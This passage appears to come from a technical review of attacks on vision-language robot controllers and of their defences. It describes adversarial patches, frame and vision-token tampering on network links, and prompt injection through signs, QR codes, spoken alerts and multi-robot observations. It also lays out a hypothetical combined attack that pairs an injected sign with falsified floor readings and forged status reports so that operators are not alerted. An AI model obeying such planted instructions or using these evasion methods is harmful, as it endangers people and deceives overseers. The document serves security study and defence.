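Each of the 150,528 values lowers the score by only about 0.00003, but these reductions add up. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a model that was 90% sure of the stairs would now give them a probability of about 7%. Random noise of the same size would hardly affect this model, because the increases and decreases in the score would mostly cancel out. If every weight had an absolute size of 0.001, random noise would typically change the score by about 0.01, almost 400 times less than the computed change.

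Real vision models are nonlinear but behave almost linearly for very small changes. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows which direction to move each value to raise the loss. They take a small step in that direction, trim any value that exceeds the limit, and repeat.

The gradient depends on the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, such as one in the Qwen family, but many providers keep the weights of their cloud models secret. An attacker without the weights has to compute the change on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target, or rely on trial and error.

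### One pattern for every frame

A change computed for one video frame may not work on the next, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that raises the model's loss across many images. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) explains that an attacker can compute such a pattern in advance and use it on images they have never seen. The attacker needs the target model, or a similar one, only while preparing the pattern. Applying the pattern to a frame takes 150,528 additions, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a millisecond.

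Universal perturbations can also target object detectors. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses an algorithm that builds a pattern from a set of training images, one at a time. For each image, it searches for a small addition to the pattern that makes the detector miss every object. It minimises the detector's total confidence in the objects it still finds, while limiting the size of the addition. On the delivery robot's edge server, such a pattern might remove the stairs from the scene description, provided the vision software recognises stairs as an object.

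### Changing the frame or the scene

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in front of the camera. It is visible and covers only part of the picture, but within that area its maker can use any colours the printer can produce. Like a deceptive sign, a patch requires no network access, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

An attacker on the link sets the pixel values directly, so angle and light don't matter. But the attacker needs a gap in the encryption, such as the unchecked certificates in ECOVACS robots, and has to alter the video as fast as it arrives. At 30 frames a second, the stream falls further and further behind if the attacker takes more than 33 milliseconds per frame on average.

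Computing a new perturbation for each frame would often be too slow. The model in Pohland and colleagues' tape task took about 60 milliseconds to produce a single answer, even on a data-centre GPU, and computing a perturbation may require many passes through a model. An attacker can easily apply a universal pattern, which is computed in advance, within the 33 milliseconds between frames. The attacker also has more time if the robot sends only one picture per decision.

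Compression is another obstacle because many image formats save space by rounding off fine detail, which can erase a change smaller than the rounding step. The attacker has to decompress each frame, add the pattern and recompress it, which either loses some of the pattern or produces a larger file. The receiving software may then shrink the image. In one simulated setup described below, the camera images measured 768 by 768 pixels and the model received them at 224 by 224, so each final pixel combined about 12 original ones. An attacker who knows about these steps can allow for them when computing the pattern.

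An attacker who can rewrite frames on the link may not need a perturbation, because they can replace a frame with a different one, which takes no mathematics and no knowledge of the model. The limit *ε* is meant to keep people from noticing a perturbation, but often nobody looks at the images on their way to a cloud model. Perturbations make more sense if an operator watches the video or if software compares each frame with the previous one.

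### Interception inside cars

Research on self-driving cars has combined interception with altered images for several years. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, describe RoboTack, a program that changes the video between a car's camera and its driving software. They assumed that the attacker has the driving software's source code and a device on the camera cable, and that the car encrypts its steering and braking commands. The cable carried the video without encryption or signatures, because protecting so much data would slow its transmission. An attacker therefore has reason to target the sensor data instead of the commands, as Dorzhiev argued for robots.

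A single false frame would have little effect, because driving software follows each vehicle or pedestrian over time. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter assumes that measurement errors are random and average out to zero. RoboTack introduces errors no larger than one standard deviation of the normal noise, but they don't average out. Over a series of frames, they can make a vehicle slowing directly ahead seem to move out of the lane.

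RoboTack uses a small neural network to choose when to attack, based on distances, speeds and accelerations. Jha and colleagues tested it on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. RoboTack forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75%) and caused accidents in 299 of 568 (53%). When they attacked random objects at random times, the car braked hard in 3 of 131 runs and had no accidents. Most of RoboTack's effect therefore came from choosing the right object and moment. It needed 14 consecutive altered frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian and 48 with a vehicle. At 30 frames a second, that would be about half a second and 1.6 seconds.

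*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) shows that an attacker does not need perturbations. The researchers' tool briefly stops the camera's video, sends prepared frames in its place, and then lets the real video resume. It can also replace only part of a frame, because each network packet carries a few rows of the image. When the false frames contained a stop sign, the object detector recognised it and triggered the driver-assistance system to stop the car.

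*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attacker who adds noise to images, blurs them or replaces whole frames before they reach the driving model. Frame rate and processing time stayed close to normal, so a monitor that checks only those would miss the attack. The effect on steering varied with the content and strength of the change. Altering the steering command after the model produced it caused a large, consistent steering bias.

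An attacker may be able to alter images without touching the cable. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates electromagnetic interference that disturbs the wires between a camera's sensor and its image processor, leaving coloured stripes across the picture. The attacker controls only where each stripe starts and how wide it is, so ten stripes would give them 20 numbers to choose, compared with 150,528 if they could set every pixel in a 224 × 224 colour image.

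In all these cases, the attacker tampers with data inside the vehicle, before any encryption on a link to the cloud would start.

### Images that travel as tokens

Some systems use split inference, in which a small part of a vision-language model runs on an edge device near the robot and the rest runs in the cloud. The part on the edge device, the image encoder, divides the picture into patches and turns them into vision tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that represents part of the image in a form the language model can process. The edge device sends the cloud these tokens and the user's text, instead of a picture or a written description, and the cloud part of the model writes the answer.

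Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied a man-in-the-middle attacker who alters vision tokens on the edge-cloud link. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker has no access to either part of the model. The attacker does not change the text because, according to Zhang and colleagues, changes to text are easier to detect.

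The attacker works under two constraints. The altered data must have the same dimensions as the original, with the same number of tokens and the same number of values in each, because otherwise the cloud software fails immediately. The attacker can also change only a limited share of the tokens, which in the main experiments was 10%. Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of change on randomly chosen tokens:

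- Permutation swaps the tokens' positions and leaves their values alone.
- Masking sets every value in a token to zero.
- Gaussian perturbation adds random noise, scaled to the token's length. (The length of a token *v*, written ‖*v*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values.)
- Sign flip replaces *v* with −*v*, which reverses its direction and keeps its length.

Zhang and colleagues' formula makes the Gaussian noise much longer than the token, although they consider the noise inconspicuous because they scale it to the token. The formula multiplies a separate random number for each of the token's *d* values by ‖*v*‖, so the noise is about √*d* times as long as the token. The data sizes they report for the smallest Qwen model imply about 2,000 values per token, which would make the noise roughly 45 times as long as the token. A simple check of token lengths would detect this noise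 but not a sign flip.

A fifth attack also flips signs but chooses the tokens instead of picking them at random. Since the attacker can't see the model, they use a stand-in for it. Models of this kind rely on self-attention, in which each token takes in information from the others according to how similar they are. The attacker can calculate a simplified version from the intercepted tokens *V* alone:

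Attn(*V*) = softmax(*VV*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

The softmax function turns the similarities into attention weights that add up to one. The attacker gives each token a selection weight *w* between 0 and 1 and replaces the token's vector *v* with (1 − 2*w*)*v*, so a weight of 0 leaves the vector unchanged and a weight of 1 reverses its sign. In 30 small steps, the attacker adjusts the selection weights to change the attention result as much as possible, then flips the sign of the tokens with the highest weights. Tokens with long vectors would otherwise dominate the selection, even though later stages of the model often cancel out differences in length, so the method penalizes selecting them.

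### Accuracy after the attack

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMBench, a general test of questions about images, with 10% of the tokens altered.

| Model | No attack | Permutation | Masking | Gaussian noise | Sign flip | Sign flip, chosen tokens |
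|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 76.5 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 49.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.9 | 79.6 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| InternVL 4B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 27.2 | 25.0 |
| InternVL 8B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| InternVL 38B | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.2 |

Qwen 72B, the largest Qwen model, lost almost no accuracy when a tenth of its tokens were masked (set to zero), but gave hardly any correct answers when the same share changed sign. It seems to handle missing information much better than wrong information, although Qwen 7B did badly with masking as well. Shuffling the tokens had little effect on any model. Qwen 72B still scored 86.1% with all tokens shuffled, perhaps because the encoder had already added some information about the surroundings to each token.

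The other three tests cover reading text in images (OCRBench), questions designed to expose visual errors (HallusionBench) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista). These are the scores before and after a sign flip on chosen tokens:

| Model | OCRBench | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 78.9 → 30.5 | 60.0 → 0.0 | 56.4 → 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.7 → 15.0 | 65.2 → 0.0 | 45.4 → 17.4 |
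| Qwen 72B | 84.0 → 2.0 | 69.6 → 0.1 | 47.3 → 15.5 |
| InternVL 4B | 81.3 → 15.7 | 69.1 → 30.3 | 49.9 → 35.0 |
| InternVL 8B | 82.7 → 65.5 | 71.4 → 69.6 | 48.7 → 42.8 |
| InternVL 38B | 86.6 → 81.2 | 75.1 → 52.3 | 56.6 → 51.7 |

The two larger InternVL models resisted the attack far better than the rest, so the headline 88-point loss is the worst case. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 72B did as badly as the smaller Qwen models.

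Choosing the tokens usually worked a little better than picking them at random, and in a few cases slightly worse. The exception is InternVL 38B on HallusionBench, which fell to 73.4% with random tokens and 52.3% with chosen ones. That model showed no similar gap on the other tests, so this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The models' resistance also depends on the 10% limit. On MMBench, InternVL 38B still scored 74.9% after a random sign flip of half its tokens, but only 10.6% when all of them were flipped. Zhang and colleagues set the limit because changing more tokens would be easier to detect, but they didn't test a detector. If the cloud software doesn't inspect the tokens, an attacker who can change 10% of them can also change the rest.

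An attacker has enough time to carry out this attack. Altering random tokens took 0.06 milliseconds, and choosing which tokens to alter took 36 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues put the time to transmit one image's tokens, about 4.8 megabytes, at 1,738 milliseconds over 5G and 6,095 milliseconds over 4G. These transmission times are also a reason to doubt that many robots will work this way, because sending one image over 5G would take about as long as the whole exchange between Ahmad and colleagues' humanoid and its cloud model.

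The researchers ran the models on a computing cluster and didn't intercept a network connection. As with the vacuum robot, properly checked TLS would prevent the attack.

### What an untargeted attack does to a robot

All of these token attacks are untargeted, meaning the attacker causes a wrong answer but doesn't choose which one. None of the four tests involves a robot, so any effect on robots is an inference.

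HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half right. A score of zero therefore suggests that the Qwen models had stopped giving usable answers. If that happened to the delivery robot's model, the orchestrator would probably find no matching skill in the reply and send no command, which would have much the same effect as jamming the link.

The InternVL models' smaller drops in accuracy may be more dangerous. A model whose accuracy falls from 75% to 52% still answers fluently, and most of its plans may look normal. The attacker can't choose a specific error, such as overlooking the stairs, but could alter every image the robot sends and wait for a harmful mistake.

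A targeted attack seems possible if the attacker knows which encoder the robot uses. The attacker could encode a picture of a level corridor and send those tokens in place of the robot's. The dimensions would match if the picture were the same size as the robot's image. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this attack, which would break two of their rules, the black-box condition and the 10% limit.

### Patches against robot-control models

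An orchestrator can reject a plan that makes no sense, but a vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, so even an untargeted attack can cause a physical action. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) identify the image encoder as the main entry point for perturbations. Most of these models use an encoder that someone else trained on web images, and robot builders usually leave it unchanged or adjust it only lightly. Models with similar encoders might therefore share weaknesses.

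Three recent studies tested this kind of attack on models that control robot arms. All three used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, attacked OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With full access to the model, they computed a patch for the robot's arm that made the robot fail every task. They also tested several kinds of random noise, which anyone on an unprotected link could add to the images without knowing anything about the model. The robot failed 48% of tasks with Gaussian noise and 85% when scattered pixels turned black or white.

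Those noise figures overstate the effect of the attacks. Yan and colleagues treat the failure rate as the attack success rate, but the robot also fails when nobody attacks it, and their results table has no undisturbed runs for comparison. In the other two studies, versions of OpenVLA failed about a quarter of LIBERO tasks without an attack, so Gaussian noise may have roughly doubled the failures. Yan and colleagues also give conflicting averages for speckle noise, 54% in the table and 83% in the text.

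In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a patch made with one model works on others. They reasoned that a model must find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the model's response to the real arm and imitates an arm, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. Even pasting an ordinary picture of a robot arm into the image raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16% to 66%.

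The computed patch covered 5% of the image and made that version fail every time. On eleven other models, to which the attacker had no access, the failure rate averaged 62%. Three of these were other versions of OpenVLA, and they failed almost every time. Four versions of a model called UniVLA averaged 74%, and four versions of CronusVLA averaged 21%, up from 8% without an attack. CronusVLA may do better because it uses several frames at a time, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also made a patch from photographs of real robots, which worked about as well, but they tested that one in the simulator too.

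Only Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, tested their attack on a physical robot. Their patch draws the model's attention to itself. Because attention weights add up to one, this leaves less attention for the gripper and the object it has to grasp. They assumed full access to the model and computed the patch over many random rotations, shifts and sizes so that it would still work after printing. In simulation, it made OpenVLA fail every task. On a tabletop arm, success across five tasks fell from 71.6% to 23.0%. It fell most on cube stacking, from 66% to 14%.

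Part of that drop may come from having any unfamiliar object on the table. In the simulation, a patch with a random pattern raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23% to 50%. Yin and Zhang ran 500 trials of the undefended arm without a patch and 500 with a computed patch, but none with a random patch, so we can't tell how much of the physical effect depends on the pattern.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Where the researchers tested it | Failures without attack | Failures with attack |
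|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, patch on the arm | The target model | Simulation | Not given | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Nothing | Simulation | Not given | 48% |
| Fu and colleagues, original model | The target model | Simulation | 16% | 100% |
| Fu and colleagues, eleven other models | A different model | Simulation | 13% | 62% |
| Yin and Zhang, OpenVLA | The target model | Simulation | 23% | 100% |
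| Yin and Zhang, printed patch | The target model | Physical arm | 28% | 77% |

None of the three studies attacked a network link. The full title of Yin and Zhang's paper mentions wireless sensor networks, but their attacker only places a patch in the workspace. Fu and colleagues pasted their patch directly into the image data, as an attacker on the link would, so their results apply better to altered video than to printed patches.

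The results are harder to apply to the delivery robot. Fu and colleagues' patch works by imitating the arm of the robot it attacks, but a delivery robot's forward-facing camera may not capture any part of the robot.

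## Instructions hidden in sensor data, alone and combined with interception

A patch that imitates a robot arm is of little use against a delivery robot, but a written sign may affect any model that can read text in images. If an attacker put a sign on a stair landing, the robot's camera would capture both the sign and the stairs, and the cloud model would have to act on one or the other.

### Choosing the words and colours

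AI models often ignore instructions on signs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues found in *CHAI* (2025) that a driving model ignored a sign telling it to go on while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours. They built a program, also called CHAI, that searches for signs that models will obey.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can place a sign in front of the camera but can't touch the robot or tamper with its video. The attacker has no access to the model's weights but can send it test images, and knows the robot's task and system prompt. They argue that such prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. An attacker who had to guess the prompt would probably do worse.

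CHAI first chooses the wording of its command. A language model suggests a short phrase, and CHAI pastes it in high-contrast lettering into several images of the scene. CHAI then asks the target model what the robot should do in each image and returns the results to the language model, which suggests another phrase. The researchers limited the list of candidates to ten phrases to reduce the number of queries. RoboPAIR refines its prompts in a similar way.

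CHAI then chooses a phrase from the list together with the colour of the letters and, for two of the three tasks, the background. It looks for the combination *π* that maximises

the number of images *i* for which *f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*)) = *yᵢ*

Here *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*) is image *i* with the sign added, *p* is the robot's usual prompt, *f* is the model, and *yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. Because the attacker sees only the model's answers and can't compute gradients, CHAI tries random combinations, keeps those that worked on the most images, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round.

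Because the score counts several images, the sign has to work from more than one view. Drone-landing signs designed for a single image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many images worked on 71% of new ones.

### Results on images and on a robot car

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. A drone had to make an emergency landing on an empty roof instead of a crowded one, another drone had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to wait for pedestrians. The drone images came from simulators and the driving images from real roads. The models were GPT-4o, which runs in the cloud, and InternVL2.5-8B, which is small enough to run on a robot.

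The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | With sign, images used to design it | With sign, new images | No sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
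| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving | InternVL | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

UC Santa Cruz, where most of the team works, gives slightly different headline rates of up to 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The paper's text also gives the 95.5% figure, although neither model's average in the paper's results table is that high.

The attack was less effective on InternVL than its success rates suggest. On new driving images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even when the image had no sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. Both models date from 2024, and if this explanation is right, later models that read better could be easier to attack, unless training also teaches them which text to ignore.

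Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in only 6.3% of cases when CHAI optimised the colours of a poorly chosen phrase. Better phrases in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and optimising both raised it to 72.8%. In the tracking task, the attack succeeded in 86.5% of cases with good wording alone. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't yet know why colour sometimes makes such a difference.

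The attacks on two of the three tasks don't need an instruction. The tracking sign labels an ordinary car as a police car, and a sign in a simulated landing marks a roof with debris as safe. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the one with debris in 92% of runs with the sign. Both signs give false information about the world, as state poisoning does, so a filter that looks for commands might miss them.

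In the physical test, the researchers put a second robot car in front of the first, so the correct answer was to stop. They placed a printed sign with an instruction to proceed either on the second car or beside it. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the second car and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

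These percentages count the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. For comparison, the researchers removed the signs entirely and did not test one with neutral text. Still, GPT-4o's explanations support their conclusion that the words were responsible. One identified the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The delivery robot's model might likewise detect the stairs and still direct the robot forward.

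A commercial robot has since responded to instructions in its surroundings too. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes a demonstration by a team called BT6 at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. BT6 connected a Unitree Go2 to two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and influenced the robot only through its standard camera and microphone. In one test, the robot's behaviour changed after it read a QR code telling it to run up to a person and jump. Antipov gives no success rates.

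### Spoken alerts that stop a robot

An attacker can also stop a robot by making it respond to a danger that doesn't exist. Steinberg and Gal gave four models a scene, a household task and a transcript of nearby speech, then added a short warning or stop command to the transcript. They chose ordinary phrases that a person might shout in an emergency and did not optimise them for any model. They did not test audio, so the results don't show how well a hidden loudspeaker would work.

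The phrases differed greatly in effect. An order addressed to the robot stopped it in 34% of trials, averaged over all models and defences. A warning of an overheating motor stopped it in 11%, and a warning of a liquid spill in only 2%. Steinberg and Gal explain that a model can check the image for a spill but not the inside of a motor. This may be part of the reason, but a warning of a gas leak, which a camera can't see either, stopped the robot in only 4% of trials.

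They then tested seven system prompts, six of them intended as defences. The table shows how often the five most effective phrases stopped the robot, averaged over the four models.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Robot stopped |
|---|---|
| Trust audio (no defence) | 67.6% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% |
| Check the alert against the picture | 30.6% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% |
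| Reason through four checks | 22.0% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% |
| Act only after three alerts within five seconds | 9.1% |

The instruction about registered voices did little because a transcript doesn't carry the sound of a voice. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable worked much better, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. A robot with this prompt would usually ignore someone shouting that it was about to hit a child.

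Some such trade-off is unavoidable if the model has only the transcript and the picture. When a true alert and a false one produce the same words in the same scene, the model receives identical input and cannot tell them apart. It would need other information, such as the motor's temperature or proof of who spoke.

Preventing a full stop didn't always keep the robot working. When prompted to distrust audio, the Qwen model stopped in only 10% of trials but failed to continue its task in 98%, usually because it spent its turn acknowledging the alert. Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of that failure rate to the attack, because the same prompt often made Qwen stall even without an attack.

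Two different alerts stopped the models more often than one alert repeated. Qwen stopped in 46% of trials when it received the same phrase twice and in 90% when it received two different phrases. Gemini's rate rose only from 75% to 78%, so the researchers' claim that varied alerts are two to four times as effective as repeated ones does not hold for every model. They suggest that models treat different alerts as independent evidence of the same emergency, although one attacker may have sent them all. This tendency could also help an attacker who controls several of a robot's sensor readings.

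### Injection into a group of robots

When one model plans for several robots, an instruction meant for one can affect the others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini controlling simulated robots in a kitchen. The robots had to put food in a fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

The system can't read text in images, so the researchers inserted the attacker's words directly into a robot's list of observations. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for a printed sign, since a real robot might misread it. But errors in reading or hearing an injection don't always weaken it. In Dorzhiev's *RIPA*, an injection garbled by speech recognition worked more often than the clean text. Direct insertion closely resembles what an attacker on an unprotected link could do, so for that attacker the rates are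 closer to an estimate than an upper bound.

With a single robot, a plain order among the observations achieved only 20% of the intended breakages, while the same order disguised as a notice about contaminated items achieved 70%. The average success rate across three kinds of wording fell as tasks got longer, from 63% for the two breakages to 15% for a sequence of four dependent actions, but an attacker needs only one action to make the delivery robot drive down the stairs.

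In tests with two robots, the researchers altered only the first robot's observations, and in all five runs the second robot carried out part of the sabotage because the model had read the notice and assigned that work to it. When they altered only the second robot's observations, the first robot was never affected. They attribute this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it reads the second robot's observations.

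Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread. In a repeat of the experiment, the second robot joined the sabotage in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. If separation made no difference, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 8% of the time, or less than 1% if the earlier five runs with a shared call are included. But separate calls don't protect a robot whose own observations contain the instruction. The robots also still shared a memory, and in five later runs a carefully written message reached the second robot through it every time, affected its stated reasoning in four runs and made it break the egg in one.

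### Why encryption delivers the sign

The camera captures the sign on the landing before TLS encrypts the image. TLS then protects the attacker's words, because nobody on the network path can blur or remove them without the receiver noticing.

Signing each frame inside the camera would not change this. The signature would correctly show that the picture came from a genuine camera, but cryptography cannot confirm whether the people who put up a sign had the right to give the robot orders.

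Burbano and colleagues considered requiring proof of who wrote a sign. They argue that this could work in a home, where it is known whose orders the robot should accept, but not on a public street or in a disaster area. On a street, a self-driving car may have to obey a temporary sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. Preventing the model from reading signs would stop the attack but would also prevent this legitimate use.

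If the link is encrypted and authenticated, the attacker can therefore manipulate only the physical scene. If it is unprotected, the attacker can also control the data the model receives about everything around the sign.

### An early plan to attack text and images together

The threat model in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (2024) includes an attacker who inserts instructions and one who replaces the camera feed with a false image. The paper also describes a false order to move left that sends a delivery robot down a staircase.

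In the experiments, GPT-4o received a camera image, a map drawn from laser readings, and an operator's instruction, and had to steer a simulated robot to a red can. The attacker changed only the instruction.

One type of injected instruction, however, depended on the image. It told the robot to turn aside when the camera showed the target, which sounds like ordinary obstacle avoidance but prevents the robot from completing its task. GPT-4o detected none of these attacks without a defence. After the researchers warned it that instructions might come from attackers and asked it to assess each input, it detected between 13% and 54% of them, depending on how often the attacks occurred.

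None of the experiments described here combines a hidden instruction with false sensor data on an intercepted link, but the delivery robot example can illustrate how such combinations might work.

### The link delivers the instruction

The attacker can draw the sign into a camera frame on the robot-edge link, or add its words to a status message, instead of printing it. They can wait until the robot faces the stairs and then add the sign to a few frames. Nobody on the landing sees anything unusual, and the attack leaves no physical evidence.

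The attacker must be able to alter telemetry on a link without working encryption or identity checks. Drawing the sign into the image is easier than adding an adversarial perturbation. Letters large enough for a model to read should survive compression that would erase small changes to pixels. The attacker also needs no copy of the model, though CHAI's results suggest that testing the wording first would help.

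Like Dorzhiev's false scans, this attack makes more sense than forging a command if the robot protects its commands better than its telemetry, or if the attacker can insert data in only one direction.

Experiments have tested how models respond to instructions inserted into sensor data. Burbano and colleagues excluded video tampering from the attack they studied, but in their main tests they pasted signs into digital images, as an attacker on the link would. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi inserted text into observations. Neither team intercepted a connection. The vacuum study comes closest to the combined attack because Shaikh and colleagues altered messages on their way to ChatGPT, but its abstract doesn't report a test of text hidden in an image or a sensor field.

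Steinberg and Gal point out that an attacker who compromised a cloud speech transcription service could add false alerts to many robots' transcripts at once. Encrypting the connection would not prevent this, because the service itself would be producing the false text.

### False readings remove the contradiction

A sign telling the delivery robot to go straight on conflicts with the floor reading of 1.6 metres. The attacker changes the reading to 0.4 metres, so the sensor data supports the instruction. The sign can be a real one on the landing or drawn into the camera frame.

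The attacker must know which readings the model receives and alter the reading when the camera sees the sign. The picture still shows the stairs. To remove that contradiction too, the attacker would have to replace part of the image or place the sign where it hides the top step.

The evidence is mixed on whether the attacker needs to do this. GPT-4o output a command for the robot car to proceed even with the obstacle in plain view, so a sign can sometimes override visible danger. But false alerts about a spill, which could be checked against the camera image, rarely worked. In *RIPA*, false range readings changed the robot's movement every time without any instruction, but none of the robot's other data contradicted them.

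Combining the two attacks has a clearer advantage when ordinary software checks the model's plan. In the 2024 study, a program compared each planned movement with the laser scan and rejected any that would cause a collision. The model might follow an injected order to drive into a wall, but the program would reject the movement. If the attacker also falsified the scan to show open space, the program would approve the movement. Falsifying the floor reading could defeat a similar check at the stairs.

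None of these studies ran the comparison needed to show whether the two attacks reinforce each other, which requires four conditions: no attack, the sign alone, the false reading alone, and both. Suppose each attack alone worked in 30% of trials. If they acted independently, at least one would succeed in 51% of trials with both (1 − 0.7²). A much higher rate would suggest that the model treats the false reading as confirmation of the sign.

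### False status hides the outcome

Suppose the robot obeys the sign, but its drop sensor stops it at the top step. The robot reports that the movement failed, but the attacker changes the report to "succeeded" and the position to one farther along the route. The edge server then has no reason to alert the operator, and the robot stays at the stairs, where someone could take the parcel.

This takes more sustained access than the other combinations. The robot sends a new image and position in every cycle, and each one could expose the false report. The attacker might have to keep replaying images from the correct corridor at a plausible pace until the theft is over.

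Shaikh and colleagues tested a related deception, in which an attacker tampered with the vacuum's messages and the user then received false feedback. Their abstract does not describe combining this deception with an instruction hidden in the scene.

The kitchen experiment suggests that an attacker may not always need to falsify the status. In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot completed both the sabotage and its real task. With several robots, this happened in 13 of 30 attacked runs. An operator who checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have seen an accurate report of success.

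## Defences for the link, the sensor data and the commands

An operator who reads only the final report may not notice an attack, so defences have to work before the robot moves. A builder can authenticate the link, check the sensor data sent over it, and check the commands that come back. Link protection depends on attackers controlling neither end. Sensor checks depend on the attacker being able to falsify only some of the data, or changing it abruptly. Command checks depend on an accurate description of the robot's surroundings, but state poisoning falsifies that description.

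### Proving who is at each end

To prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, a robot must check the server's certificate and the name on it, and refuse to connect if either is wrong. Most TLS software does this by default. Doing so would fix the vulnerability in the ECOVACS robots and, apparently, the one in the G1's chatbot.

With mutual authentication, the server also requires a certificate from the robot, so an attacker can't submit false telemetry just by connecting. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) treats Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark. Spot uses TLS with certificates on both sides and a different encryption key for each robot, so someone who takes one robot apart to get its key can impersonate only that robot. The server must still limit each robot to its own data, which Shark's cloud service did not do.

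The robot also has to keep its key secret. An intruder can copy a key that is stored in an ordinary file, as it is on the G1. A security chip can sign messages without releasing the key, but an intruder who controls the robot could still use the chip to sign false messages.

### Security for ROS 2 messages

On the robot-edge link, the SROS2 tools help developers switch on the optional security features of DDS. Each program gets a certificate and a list of the topics it may read and publish, so an outsider could no longer publish a false laser scan the way Dorzhiev's attacker did.

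According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, setting up the DDS security features requires developers to create a certificate for every program, write the permission files and distribute the credentials, and many teams skip all of these steps. *SROS2* (2022) attributes this partly to hard-to-use tools and offers a six-step method for securing a system gradually. It cites a survey in which 73% of participants felt they had invested too little in protecting their robots. That figure measures opinion about security in general, not how many robots have the DDS features switched on.

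Security also adds delay, but measurements differ on whether it slows small or large messages more. In *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018), SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some tests on a wired network, and encryption added more delay as messages grew. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security slowed small messages most, because encrypting and checking each message adds a fixed overhead. Delays for larger messages varied about as much without security as with it. Sending small messages in batches reduced the overhead. The studies are eight years apart, so newer software and hardware may explain the difference.

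A few extra milliseconds hardly matter to a robot that waits 1.6 seconds for a cloud model, but they matter more to a four-legged robot whose controller exchanges 100 to 1,000 messages a second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that Deng and colleagues found several flaws in SROS2 in 2022, including one that let a program keep its access after the operator had revoked its certificate. In 2025, other researchers showed that a tampered copy of the SROS2 tools could leak the keys while creating them. The attacker would then hold valid credentials even though the robot was running with every security feature on.

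### Replayed and delayed messages

A valid signature shows who sent a command but not when, so it doesn't stop an attacker from replaying an old one. To prevent replays, the sender adds a number that rises with each message and signs it along with the command. The robot rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. TLS does this automatically and uses new keys for each connection. A builder who signs commands without TLS has to add the numbering and store the last accepted number where it survives a restart.

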